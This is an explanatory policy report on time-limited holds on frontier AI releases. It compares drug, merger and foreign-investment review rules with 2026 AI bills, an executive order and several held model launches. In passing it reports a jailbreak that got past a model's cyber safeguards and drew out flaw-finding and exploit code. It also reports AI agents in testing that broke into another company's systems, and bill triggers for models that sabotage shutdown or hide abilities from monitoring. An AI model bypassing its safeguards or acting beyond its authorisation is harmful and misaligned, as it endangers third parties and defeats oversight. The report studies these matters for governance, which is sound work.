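# Time-Limited Holds on Frontier AI Model Releases, Modeled on FDA Clinical Holds and Merger Waiting Periods

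## What a time-limited hold on a model release is

A time-limited hold is an order that stops a company from releasing a new AI model for a fixed number of days. A safety committee, either within the company or created by law, imposes it after finding a reason for concern. When the days run out, the release may go ahead unless someone with authority has acted. The idea is modeled on older rules for drug trials, company mergers and foreign investment, which give officials a set time to object before a private plan proceeds. As of December 2026, no known law gives a safety committee exactly this power over AI models, though company commitments, bills in Congress and a White House executive order of June 2026 address parts of it.

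### Testing, shipping and the launch date

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so they tend to count the computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives (2026), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Congress in June 2026 for rules that would start at 10²⁵ operations and cover only developers with large AI revenues or research budgets.

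A developer releases a model by letting outsiders use it. Usually the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still change or withdraw it. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can keep a copy.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, staff first test a model for safety against graded risk tiers in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model in the top cyber tier could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. Staff begin with large-scale tests that measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. These can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI may then bring in experts to attack the model by hand and outside evaluators to run slower studies. An internal Safety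 Advisory Group makes recommendations. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

None of this produces a simple pass or fail. OpenAI calls its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment", and it treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound because better tools may later draw more out of the same model. Two competent people can therefore disagree about the same results. A tester may want another two weeks to try to explain an odd result, while someone who wants to ship may object that customers are waiting, a rival is about to launch, and there will always be another test to run.

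The disagreement gets sharper as the launch approaches. Release-date pressure is the pull on reviewers and developers to finish or cut short a review because a launch date is near. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024, accusing it of neglecting safety culture in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). The money behind each launch has grown since then. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that capital on this scale is a bet on speed.

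Developers sometimes delay a model despite pressure to release it. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model about a week before its planned launch and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). On 28 September 2026, it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to open its developer conference, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI made both decisions itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and a hold rule concerns cases where they are required to.

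### How a waiting period and a hold fit together

A waiting period is a fixed time after filing during which every filer must wait, even if nobody objects or suspects a problem. A hold applies to one release, and the committee must have found a reason for it. Lawyers call both suspensory because the filer may not proceed while the review is pending. Under a deemed approval rule, the filer may proceed if the reviewer has not responded by the end of the period.

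The timeline below puts the pieces in order. Its figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that the developer hopes to launch on day 20.

| Day | What happens | If nobody acts by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files its test results and its release plan | The waiting period runs |
| 1–14 | Every filer waits while the committee reads and asks questions | The release may go ahead on day 15 |
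| 15–44 | The committee has found a gap in the tests and imposed a 30-day hold | The hold lapses and the release may go ahead on day 45 |
| 45–74 | The committee has extended the hold once, with written reasons, and has asked a body with the power to forbid the release to decide | The release may go ahead on day 75 |

The wait here ends before the planned launch, so a developer whose filing raises no problems loses no time, while one with a problem misses its launch date by 25 to 55 days. From day 14 onwards the default favours the developer, because somebody has to act before a known date to keep the model back. A careful rule would separately state whether the lapse also counts as a finding that the model is safe.

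### Hold, veto and advice

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has at different times held a weaker and a stronger power than a time-limited hold. OpenAI (2024) set up the committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member, to make recommendations to the full board. The board could still release a model against the committee's advice.

Four months later the committee had a new chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, and Altman was no longer on it. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed", so a hold had a condition for ending but no end date.

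The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), part of the settlement that let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company under a nonprofit, goes further. It confirms that the committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. It sets no time limit on the halt, so the committee in effect has a veto that can be permanent. It also requires committee members to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions and to ignore stockholders' financial interests, in an attempt to shut out pressure to meet release dates.

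A time-limited hold is stronger than advice but weaker than a veto. The company cannot overrule it while it is in force, and the committee cannot make it permanent on its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can stop a frontier system, excluding anyone who can only recommend stopping or request a delay. They find that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop a system. A committee that can impose a time-limited hold meets their standard, but only until the hold expires.

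Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until a regulator approves it, whereas under a time-limited hold, the developer can release it when the hold expires if the committee has not acted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could in time use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models.

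### The case for a time limit

A committee is more likely to use a 30-day hold than an outright ban, because a hold requires only a good question about the release. A ban would destroy the product, and members are seldom sure enough to do that near a launch.

Britain's House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of Parliament, has long experience with both delays and vetoes. It can only delay most bills. The UK government's *Making the law*, a chapter from a royal commission on the Lords, explains that the Parliament Act of 1911 let the elected House of Commons pass most bills over the Lords' objection after three sessions, and that the 1949 Act cut this to two. The Lords kept an absolute veto over secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing Acts, but hardly ever use it. Lord Wakeham, who chaired the commission, argued in Hansard's *Strathclyde Review Debate*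 (2016) that replacing the veto with a power to make the Commons think again would give the Lords "not less but more influence". The commission had suggested a power to delay such rules for three months, which peers discussed in Hansard (2000).

Bank supervisors also seem to use their strongest power rarely. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe powers ranging from sending a letter to revoking a licence, and say that supervisors use the weaker ones a thousand times for every use of the strongest. The number is surely a figure of speech, but the pattern is plausible and fits their example of failure. The Swiss supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but had still not used the strongest one when the bank collapsed in 2023.

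In AI, too, a body with the power to halt releases seems mostly to have asked for time. Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that OpenAI's committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" twice, and that its questions had held up other models many times. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks OpenAI's promises to the state attorneys general, quotes this testimony and notes that the public does not know when or why the delays happened. The evidence is thin, since it is one member's account of his own committee.

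But the Lords and OpenAI's committee each had a veto in reserve, which weakens the inference. In October 2015 the Lords held up rules cutting tax credits, a benefit for people on low pay, until ministers supplied more information, and the government then dropped the cuts. Baroness Andrews, questioning a minister in a UK Parliament committee, recalled the view that the motion, meant only to delay, had become "in effect a Motion to reject" because of how the government reacted. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, feared that the reform Wakeham favoured would remove the one part of the process that worked. The record therefore supports giving reviewers a power to delay, but it is much weaker support for making that their only power.

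The other argument for a time limit is that, without one, a committee whose consent is required can block a release by failing to meet, and nobody has to defend the decision. With a time limit, the committee must give a reason by a set date to block the release, and the developer can plan around that date. This matters for committees with few resources. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

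### The case against

The same shortage of staff is also an argument against the time limit. If there are too few reviewers to finish on time, a dangerous model can be released when the clock expires, whereas under a veto it would be held until someone approved it. Whether a wrong release is worse than a wrong hold depends on the model. Wrongly releasing a modest upgrade may do little harm if the developer can withdraw it the next morning, but published weights can't be withdrawn. "This one can't be deprecated," OpenAI's research head Aidan Clark wrote of the open-weight model the company delayed in July 2025. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent it beforehand. By that standard, a rule that releases such a model by default is hard to defend.

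A developer can also wait out the hold without fixing the problem. If a hold lasts at most 30 days, a company can file 30 days earlier and still launch on its planned date. A developer caught by surprise loses valuable weeks in a fast-moving market, but it still doesn't have to fix anything. Waiting gains the developer little if the committee uses the hold to run the missing test and somebody with the power to forbid the release will read the result before the hold expires. If neither is true, the critics are right that the hold only delays the release.

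Some problems also take longer to understand than a short hold would last. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents being tested. They understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. By then, the agents had broken into another company's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues put the delay at about two months and warn against deriving a general ratio from one case. The models were also still in testing and had not been released. But a 30-day hold starting at the first signs in May would have expired before anyone understood what they meant.

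### Three models and four choices

A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which lasts until the FDA lifts it.

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents in a "second request", but it needs a court to block the deal permanently.

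The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It conducts a 45-day review and may follow it with a 45-day investigation. Only the President can prohibit a deal, and must decide within 15 days.

Adapting clinical holds and merger waiting periods to AI requires four choices, one of which is when the clock starts. California's agreement with OpenAI, for example, requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give 21 days' notice of changes of corporate control, and a notice with missing information does not count as filed. That clause does not cover model releases, but without a similar rule for them, a developer could start the clock with an incomplete filing.

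Another choice is how long the hold lasts, which depends on how long the tests take and how much delay a developer will tolerate before it looks for ways around the rule. The rule must also set out what can extend the hold and who can extend it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single government-backed AI programme, would let any worried member of staff trigger a first halt and would require more senior approval the longer the pause lasts. The last choice is what happens when the hold expires. The developer might receive full approval or only permission to proceed at its own risk, or a higher body might have to decide. A developer nearing its launch date will behave differently under each.

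## Review periods in AI laws, bills and company commitments

As of December 2026, US federal agencies can examine a frontier model before its release if the developer agrees. Apart from the June 2026 restrictions on particular models, nothing at the federal level requires the developer to wait for the findings. Some bills in Congress would require developers to hand over a model a few weeks before launch, and others would let an official stop a launch, but hardly any would do both. A time-limited hold needs both, because officials without advance access may not learn of a danger until launch day, and they need the authority to stop the release if they find one earlier.

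### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".

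Those partners are outside organisations that the developer and the government choose together. They get the model before others so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access, not at the public launch, which may come later. Thirty days is also a maximum, so under the order's wording a developer that offers five days still takes part.

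The order also expressly rules out using this scheme to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government gets no veto and that developers still control when a model is publicly released. Suppose the NSA's testers find on day 12 that a model can break into the control systems of a power grid. Officials can warn the developer, help patch the flaws and try to persuade it to wait. If it refuses, they would need authority under some other law to delay the release, since the order gives them none.

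An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it in late May but held off after industry objected, according to an adviser quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The objectors included David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

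A voluntary review can still affect a launch date, which may explain why companies fought over the length of a review they could decline. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. WilmerHale expects that the scheme may become part of government purchasing standards and contracts. Refusing a review could then be expensive for a developer that sells to the government.

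The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the agencies had met the deadline, but the official would not describe the framework's contents or say when it would start, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unpublished but not classified.

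Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell when the 30 days start, whether an incomplete submission counts, or whether companies have privately agreed not to launch while tests are still running. It is therefore unclear whether the participants have accepted anything close to a hold.

The Commerce Department already had its own testing arrangements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. WilmerHale reads the executive order as building on these agreements and adding a classified layer run by the security agencies.

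### Bills that would make early access compulsory

Senator Josh Hawley responded to the order by calling for mandatory reviews, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported. In September 2025, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced systems. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine for non-compliance at a minimum of $1 million a day. The bill's 90-day period is the time the department would have to set up its programme after the law passed, not a period for reviewing each model. The last action Legisletter lists is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

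Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 comes closer to a waiting period. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA a model's weights and the details needed to run it at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The wait would apply even if nobody had raised a concern.

It could also launch on 22 March even if the NSA was still testing. Every developer would have to wait, but as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out, the bill does not make release depend on the agency finishing its work. The fines start at $100,000 a day for as long as the model stays available. At that rate, a three-week violation would cost $2.1 million, which a large developer might be willing to pay to beat a rival to market.

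Warner later sought access 45 days before release, in a bill that opponents blocked on 29 September 2026. A longer period would give testers a better chance of finishing, but it would not replace a power to act on their findings.

### Bills that would let officials stop a release

A Senate bill from December 2024 came close to combining the two parts. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which expired when that Congress ended two weeks later. A developer would have tested its model with an evaluation designed by a new Commerce Department office, then submitted the results with a written notice. The under secretary heading the office could have opened a review and would have had 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it.

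The under secretary could then have prohibited deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A developer barred from deploying could have asked for a second review and also appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Each step had a 90-day limit, so a developer that used both in turn might have waited about nine months for a final decision.

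The bill made it a crime to knowingly deploy a model that the under secretary had prohibited, but it did not expressly forbid deploying one that was still under review. A developer could have submitted its notice and launched the model the next day. The bill let the Secretary set timelines by regulation, which might have closed this gap.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the main bill now before Congress, has a detailed hold but no waiting period. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed it from a 269-page discussion draft, which Roll Call described in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). A month later another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September markup, the session at which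 a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No committee vote is known to have followed.

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The tester in the previous section who wants two more weeks to explain an odd score could not get them under section 8 unless the score indicated such a risk.

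The hold has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. The Secretary can issue the provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on day 10, the ruling is due by day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the developer asks on day 1, the ruling is due by day 31, and the provisional order lapses a week after the ruling unless a final order has replaced it.

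A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A model could stay off the market for 135 days before the first renewal. The developer may apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

The Secretary could also impose a partial hold, which would stop some uses or users and allow others. For instance, an order might keep a model from the general public while hospitals keep using it, or block only access that lacks a named safeguard. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

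The bill does not require developers to give notice before a launch. They must publish a safety report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the Secretary might not see it until launch day. Earlier warning could come from the independent verifiers that the largest developers would have to hire. Verifiers would examine both released models and those in internal use, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Otherwise, they would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information or changes to a model overturned an earlier favourable finding. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, but the bill does not require verifiers to report before each launch. The hold would therefore work well against a danger somebody has already noticed, but less well against one that only a review of the finished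 model would reveal.

#### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block some models it judged unsafe. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts who would test their models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that developers could challenge a decision in federal court. By mid-September the senators had not published a text or settled how strong the power would be, so the terms that matter most here, including any time limit, were still open.

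Anthropic's own draft bill would require the Commerce Department to prove its case in federal court before blocking a model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, and the department would then have to petition the court to block the model. The bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion as the FRONTIER Act.

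But the two proposals involve the courts at different stages. Under the FRONTIER Act, the suspension takes effect as soon as the developer receives the order, and no court can review a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to persuade a judge first. This guards against an official who might block a release to punish a company or help its rival, which is a serious concern when one cabinet member holds the power. But the developer may launch the model while the judge is still considering the case. US merger law also sends the government to court, but unlike Anthropic's draft, it makes the companies wait first, so a case can start before the deal closes.

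Critics reacted angrily to the draft. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, objected that it made models much harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The 72-hour rule would have little effect if developers could choose an evaluator unlikely to find anything to report. Anthropic told lawmakers it would revise the wording on which state laws the bill would override, calling it "not precise enough", but that change would not affect the court petition.

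#### Shutdown orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9917 on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, focuses more on stopping models than on delaying them. The bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use those means.

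The bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* would allow an order only after an incident. The triggers include unintended conduct by a model that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Most such incidents would involve a model already in use. Two other triggers, a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown or hiding an ability from monitoring, could occur in a laboratory before launch, so the bill might delay a release in those cases. A developer would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration of an order.

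### State laws

Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The law gives officials no fixed period in which to object to a release, but disclosure can affect a launch date indirectly, because a company may hesitate to release a model if it must publish a worrying test result.

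The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including any requirement for outside certification or approval before release. A state therefore could not make up for the lack of a federal waiting period by requiring an auditor's sign-off before launch. The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the July bill has no such end date.

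### Committees inside companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest standing power to hold back a release. Under the company's 2025 terms with state attorneys general, its halts have no end date. The committee can act without showing that a catastrophe is imminent, which the FRONTIER Act would require of the Secretary of Commerce, and without persuading a judge, which Anthropic's draft would require. It can also see a model long before launch, but its power covers only OpenAI's own models.

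The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes a promise of an independent board committee. The promise would amount to a hold only if the committee could stop a launch without management's consent. A committee that could only advise, as OpenAI's could at first, could not delay a launch on its own, however independent its members were.

### What happens if nobody acts

The table compares the main instruments, with their status in brackets.

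| Instrument | Who decides | Period | Must the developer wait? | Grounds for stopping release | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order (in force) | Developer, after NSA-led tests | Up to 30 days' access | No | None | Developer picks the date |
| Warner's S. 5061 (introduced) | Developer, after giving the NSA access | At least 21 days; 45 in the later, blocked bill | Yes, but not for test results | Failure to give access brings fines | Developer may launch |
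| Romney's Senate bill (died in January 2025) | Commerce under secretary | 90 days | Not expressly | Poorly controlled weapons or cyber risks | Prohibition, or developer may launch |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days, then 90, renewable | Only under an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Order lapses |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (no text by mid-September) | Federal government | Not settled | Only if blocked | Model judged unsafe | Developer may go to court |
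| Anthropic's draft (revision promised) | Federal court | 72 hours for evaluators to report | Only if the court blocks release | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophe | Court decides |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) | Secretary of Homeland Security | 48 hours to seek reconsideration | Only under an order | A listed incident | Developer may petition |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developer | None | No | None; the law relies on disclosure | Developer picks the date |
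| OpenAI's committee (2025 terms) | Board committee | No limit | Only if the committee halts release | Safety concerns | Committee lifts the halt |

The executive order and S. 5061 give reviewers access, but release does not depend on what the reviewers find. The order, the FRONTIER Act and Romney's bill all lack a deemed approval provision. Such a provision would have little use in them, because deemed approval matters where a company needs permission to proceed, and under all three a developer may release its model unless someone stops it.

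Under Romney's bill, the under secretary could prohibit a model only by notifying the developer within five days of finishing the review. An under secretary who missed that deadline might have lost the power to prohibit the model, though the bill did not treat lateness as consent.

The FRONTIER Act would penalise government delay more heavily. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same release unless the facts have materially changed. A Secretary who has not issued a final order by day 45 therefore loses the power to stop the model on the existing evidence. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the President could not restrict it on that ground either.

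## Frontier models whose release was held back

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models within two weeks of each other, although none of the bills in Congress was law at the time. In September, OpenAI shelved a model after testing it, and in November, Anthropic postponed training one. No one in any of the four cases had to make a decision by a preset deadline.

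| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held it back | Commerce Department, by order | White House offices, by request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Stage | Three days after launch | At launch | Before launch | Before training |
| Stated ground | A way round the cyber safeguards | Cyber abilities | Poor results in alignment tests | Security and alignment not yet good enough |
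| What stayed available | Anthropic's other models | A preview for about 20 customers | Models already on sale | Models already on sale |
| End date | None known | None, though OpenAI expected weeks | None known | January at the earliest |
| Who could lengthen it | Commerce | The administration, while OpenAI went along | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| How it ended | Agreement on a new safeguard, after 18 days | Commerce approval, after 13 days | OpenAI released a later model in November | Still running in early December |

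### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

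At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

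Commerce used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The controls can apply inside the United States, so they covered a foreign engineer in California. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

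This was formally a partial hold, since Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A partial hold only works if the developer can enforce its limits on the day it takes effect. It would have been easier for Anthropic to keep serving a list of named hospitals, for example, than to check the nationality of millions of users.

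The order was also closer to a recall than to a hold. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Officials could therefore have raised concerns before launch, but no rule set a deadline for doing so or limited how they could act on later evidence.

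The evidence that did arrive was a report from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had found prompts that bypassed the safeguards and led the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

#### The dispute over the evidence

Officials feared that outsiders would use such a bypass, known as a jailbreak, to reach the dangerous abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. The Amazon report convinced them that this was about to happen, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. They had some reason to worry, because only the safeguards separated the public model from Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range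 of harmful abilities. David Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. When it gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved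 customers*).

The critics are more convincing about what Amazon found. It is harder to settle whether a small hole in the safeguards meant that a large one was close, and neither side had an agreed standard to cite. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A jailbreak that let a beginner take down power grids with one prompt would score high on most of the measures.

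Anthropic also objected to the procedure. Commerce did not detail the national security concern in its letter, and by that evening the company had received only oral evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that if regulators recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could launch anything, because nobody knows how to prevent them all.

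The department's motives were also open to question. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing. This does not show that Commerce was punishing the company, and the administration restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later. But because the order gave no detailed reasons, outsiders had little way to tell whether it was a punishment.

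#### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but a few known security teams are easier to supervise than the general public. Restoring it first made sense if officials were worried mainly about who would use the model.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. While the model was off, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often.

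The safety benefit of those 18 days is unclear. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department stopped a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, to close a gap that may have given attackers nothing new.

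Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The President's executive order, signed four weeks earlier, had ruled out using its voluntary scheme to create a permit requirement, but Commerce got much the same result under a different law. Anthropic mentions no end date for the controls in either of its two accounts, and without one Commerce did not have to justify an extension. Commerce could keep the controls in place until it was satisfied, and Anthropic learned through negotiation what that would take.

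### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company's next model to go to a short list of trusted partners first. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described it as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

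OpenAI began the limited preview two days later. It covered the whole GPT-5.6 series: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The officials were concerned about cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Sol helped people find and fix flaws more than it helped them attack, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI conceded that combining the model with other tools might create risks it had not foreseen.

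Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which sounds like notification. But Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". O'Brien reported that about 20 customers had approval and that OpenAI had named none of them.

OpenAI complied but complained publicly. It said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people defending computer networks (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The company could in principle have refused, because it had received a request, not an order, but it had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's main product off the market in an evening.

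The models became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Commerce approved the launch after CAISI ran more tests, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* (The Decoder, citing Axios). The article also notes that no binding standards for such releases existed. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) called GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model cleared through a government access process.

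Those 13 days are shorter than the 14 that some industry officials had wanted in the executive order, but the restriction lasted 15 days if counted from the day Altman told his staff. The review itself probably took longer still, because OpenAI had shown officials the models' capabilities before the preview. Without a rule for when to start counting, a company and a regulator could accurately describe the same review as lasting two weeks or a month.

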